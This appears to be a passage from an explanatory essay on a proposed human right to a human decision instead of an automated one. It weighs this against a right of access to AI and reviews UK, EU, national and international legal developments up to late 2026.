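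A French-style ban on automated decisions would prevent this arrangement, but a right of appeal would not. Forms of the right that let software make the initial decision are therefore much better candidates for universal status.

International law offers two models for the remaining burden. States that join the ICCPR must respect its rights at once. States that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commit to realising its rights progressively, using the maximum of their available resources. The resemblance between a right to a human decision and the right to a fair trial suggests the stricter model, but many countries could not immediately provide human review of every refused benefit or loan. The encyclopedia describes mixtures of rights and goals that include some immediate duties. A state could owe everyone a human decision on detention or deportation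 from the start, and extend human review to other decisions as it trained more officials.

Scarcity also makes the right more important in some places. Bhorat warns that automated systems can cut off public services for people in marginalised communities or those with little technology. A claimant without a phone or a reliable internet connection may be unable to use the system or appeal against its decisions. She needs a staffed office, but she is likely to live where the government has the fewest staff to send.

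### A claim to the machine

Some people will want AI, rather than a human, to make a decision. The covenant on economic, social and cultural rights recognises a right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". Shany calls this right relatively obscure, but he uses it to support his proposed right of access to AI systems. He thinks people could also demand AI under their rights to health and education, or to get public benefits or compensation quickly.

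A right of access to AI has firmer support in existing treaties than a right to a human decision. Shany thinks courts could read the former into those treaties with relative ease, but that a general right to a human decision would have to be new. The right of access he describes covers only systems that are reasonably available and cleared for use. Poorer states may take time to provide them, and any state may restrict systems that are unsafe or that threaten other people's rights.

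Some people would benefit from dealing with a machine for reasons other than its accuracy. Huq gives the example of Woebot, a therapy chatbot that had between one and two million users when he wrote. Some users found it easier to talk to than a person because they didn't feel judged. Huq suspects that welfare claimants might feel the same.

The two claims are often compatible, because a person can benefit from a machine without having it make the decision. A patient may want AI to examine her scan and a doctor to decide with her whether to operate. A benefits claimant may want software to find an error in her file and an official to correct it.

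The right to a human decision and the right to health conflict when a government can pay for only one. Imagine a region where the only radiologist can read 5,000 scans a year, but 40,000 people need one. An AI system could read them all about as accurately. If the health ministry required a human diagnosis, 35,000 people would go without. Their right to health would be a strong reason to use the AI system, and a patient who wanted the radiologist might have to wait behind those whose scans were difficult for the system to read. A right to a human decision could still allow patients to ask for the radiologist, but it could not guarantee them priority.

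### What states have done since 2024

In 2023 Shany expected political support for the right to grow as more countries adopted it. By December 2026 the record was mixed, and the two places with the most developed general rules had moved towards allowing more automation.

The United Kingdom went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made automation the default for most decisions. The British right is now much closer to a right of appeal.

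In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. It would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone, and made clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A lender could then have said that automated scoring was necessary for a loan even if a clerk could have assessed the application. The law firm Steptoe expected the package to "significantly alter" the EU's approach to automated decisions.

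The member states resisted, at least at first. They negotiate through the Council of the EU, which is separate from the Council of Europe. An early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the wording of Article 22 is not yet settled.

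Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly added narrower protections. Shany noted in 2023 that several American states had included a version of the right in consumer privacy laws, and Georgia has since added its rule on health insurers. Italy's AI law of 2025 lets people ask for explanations of significant decisions that involve AI, and it keeps judges and officials responsible for their rulings and administrative decisions. South Korea's AI law of the same year requires companies to tell users in advance about certain kinds of AI and promotes access to AI for everyone, but those provisions don't entitle anyone to a human decision.

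The international texts are weaker still. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to take measures to respect dignity and individual autonomy and to ensure adequate oversight of AI, but it does not give people a specific right to a human decision. Its drafters considered including a detailed list of rights, but people involved in the negotiations told Shany that the drafters dropped the idea because agreement seemed politically impossible. The treaty had not entered into force by November 2025.

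All UN member states promised in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to promote "robust human oversight" of AI. Shany had suggested in 2023 that a General Assembly or Human Rights Council resolution could speed up recognition of the right. In 2025 he found that hopes for leadership from UN human rights bodies remained "largely unmet". Most of the experts he consulted thought a global treaty on AI and human rights was unlikely, and he attributed their pessimism partly to international tensions and the American government's hostility to regulating AI.

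States are extending duties to explain and oversee automated decisions, and some are requiring human involvement in particular fields. Support for a general right to a human decision has weakened in the UK and is under pressure in the EU. This counts against Shany's forecast that the right was well on its way to universal recognition, at least for the near future.

The Commission's package is weaker evidence about whether the right is justified. The Commission presented it as simplification, and a government that drops a protection because companies find it burdensome has not shown that people don't need it. Human rights exist partly to withstand that kind of pressure. The earlier spread of the right was also weak evidence, since many countries had copied European law. *The right to human decision* adds that governments' proposals for such a right have received relatively little public attention,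 so even the endorsements are poor evidence of what most people think they are owed.

The retreat would be more informative if governments had tried human review properly and found that it did more harm than good, or that they could not staff it. Some research on bail judges and probation officers suggests that human review may do more harm than good, but governments have not generally cited this as their reason. Their choices suggest that lawmakers find it easiest to accept a right to appeal to a person and human control over a few high-stakes decisions.

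Support for the right is weak today but may grow. Shany recalls that work on what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights began during the Second World War, when agreement between the major powers looked very unlikely. The declaration was not binding when the UN adopted it in 1948, but states turned its contents into treaties in 1966. Shany also cites the guiding principles on business and human rights that the UN endorsed in 2011. They have influenced national and European laws, but efforts to turn them into a binding treaty have so far failed.
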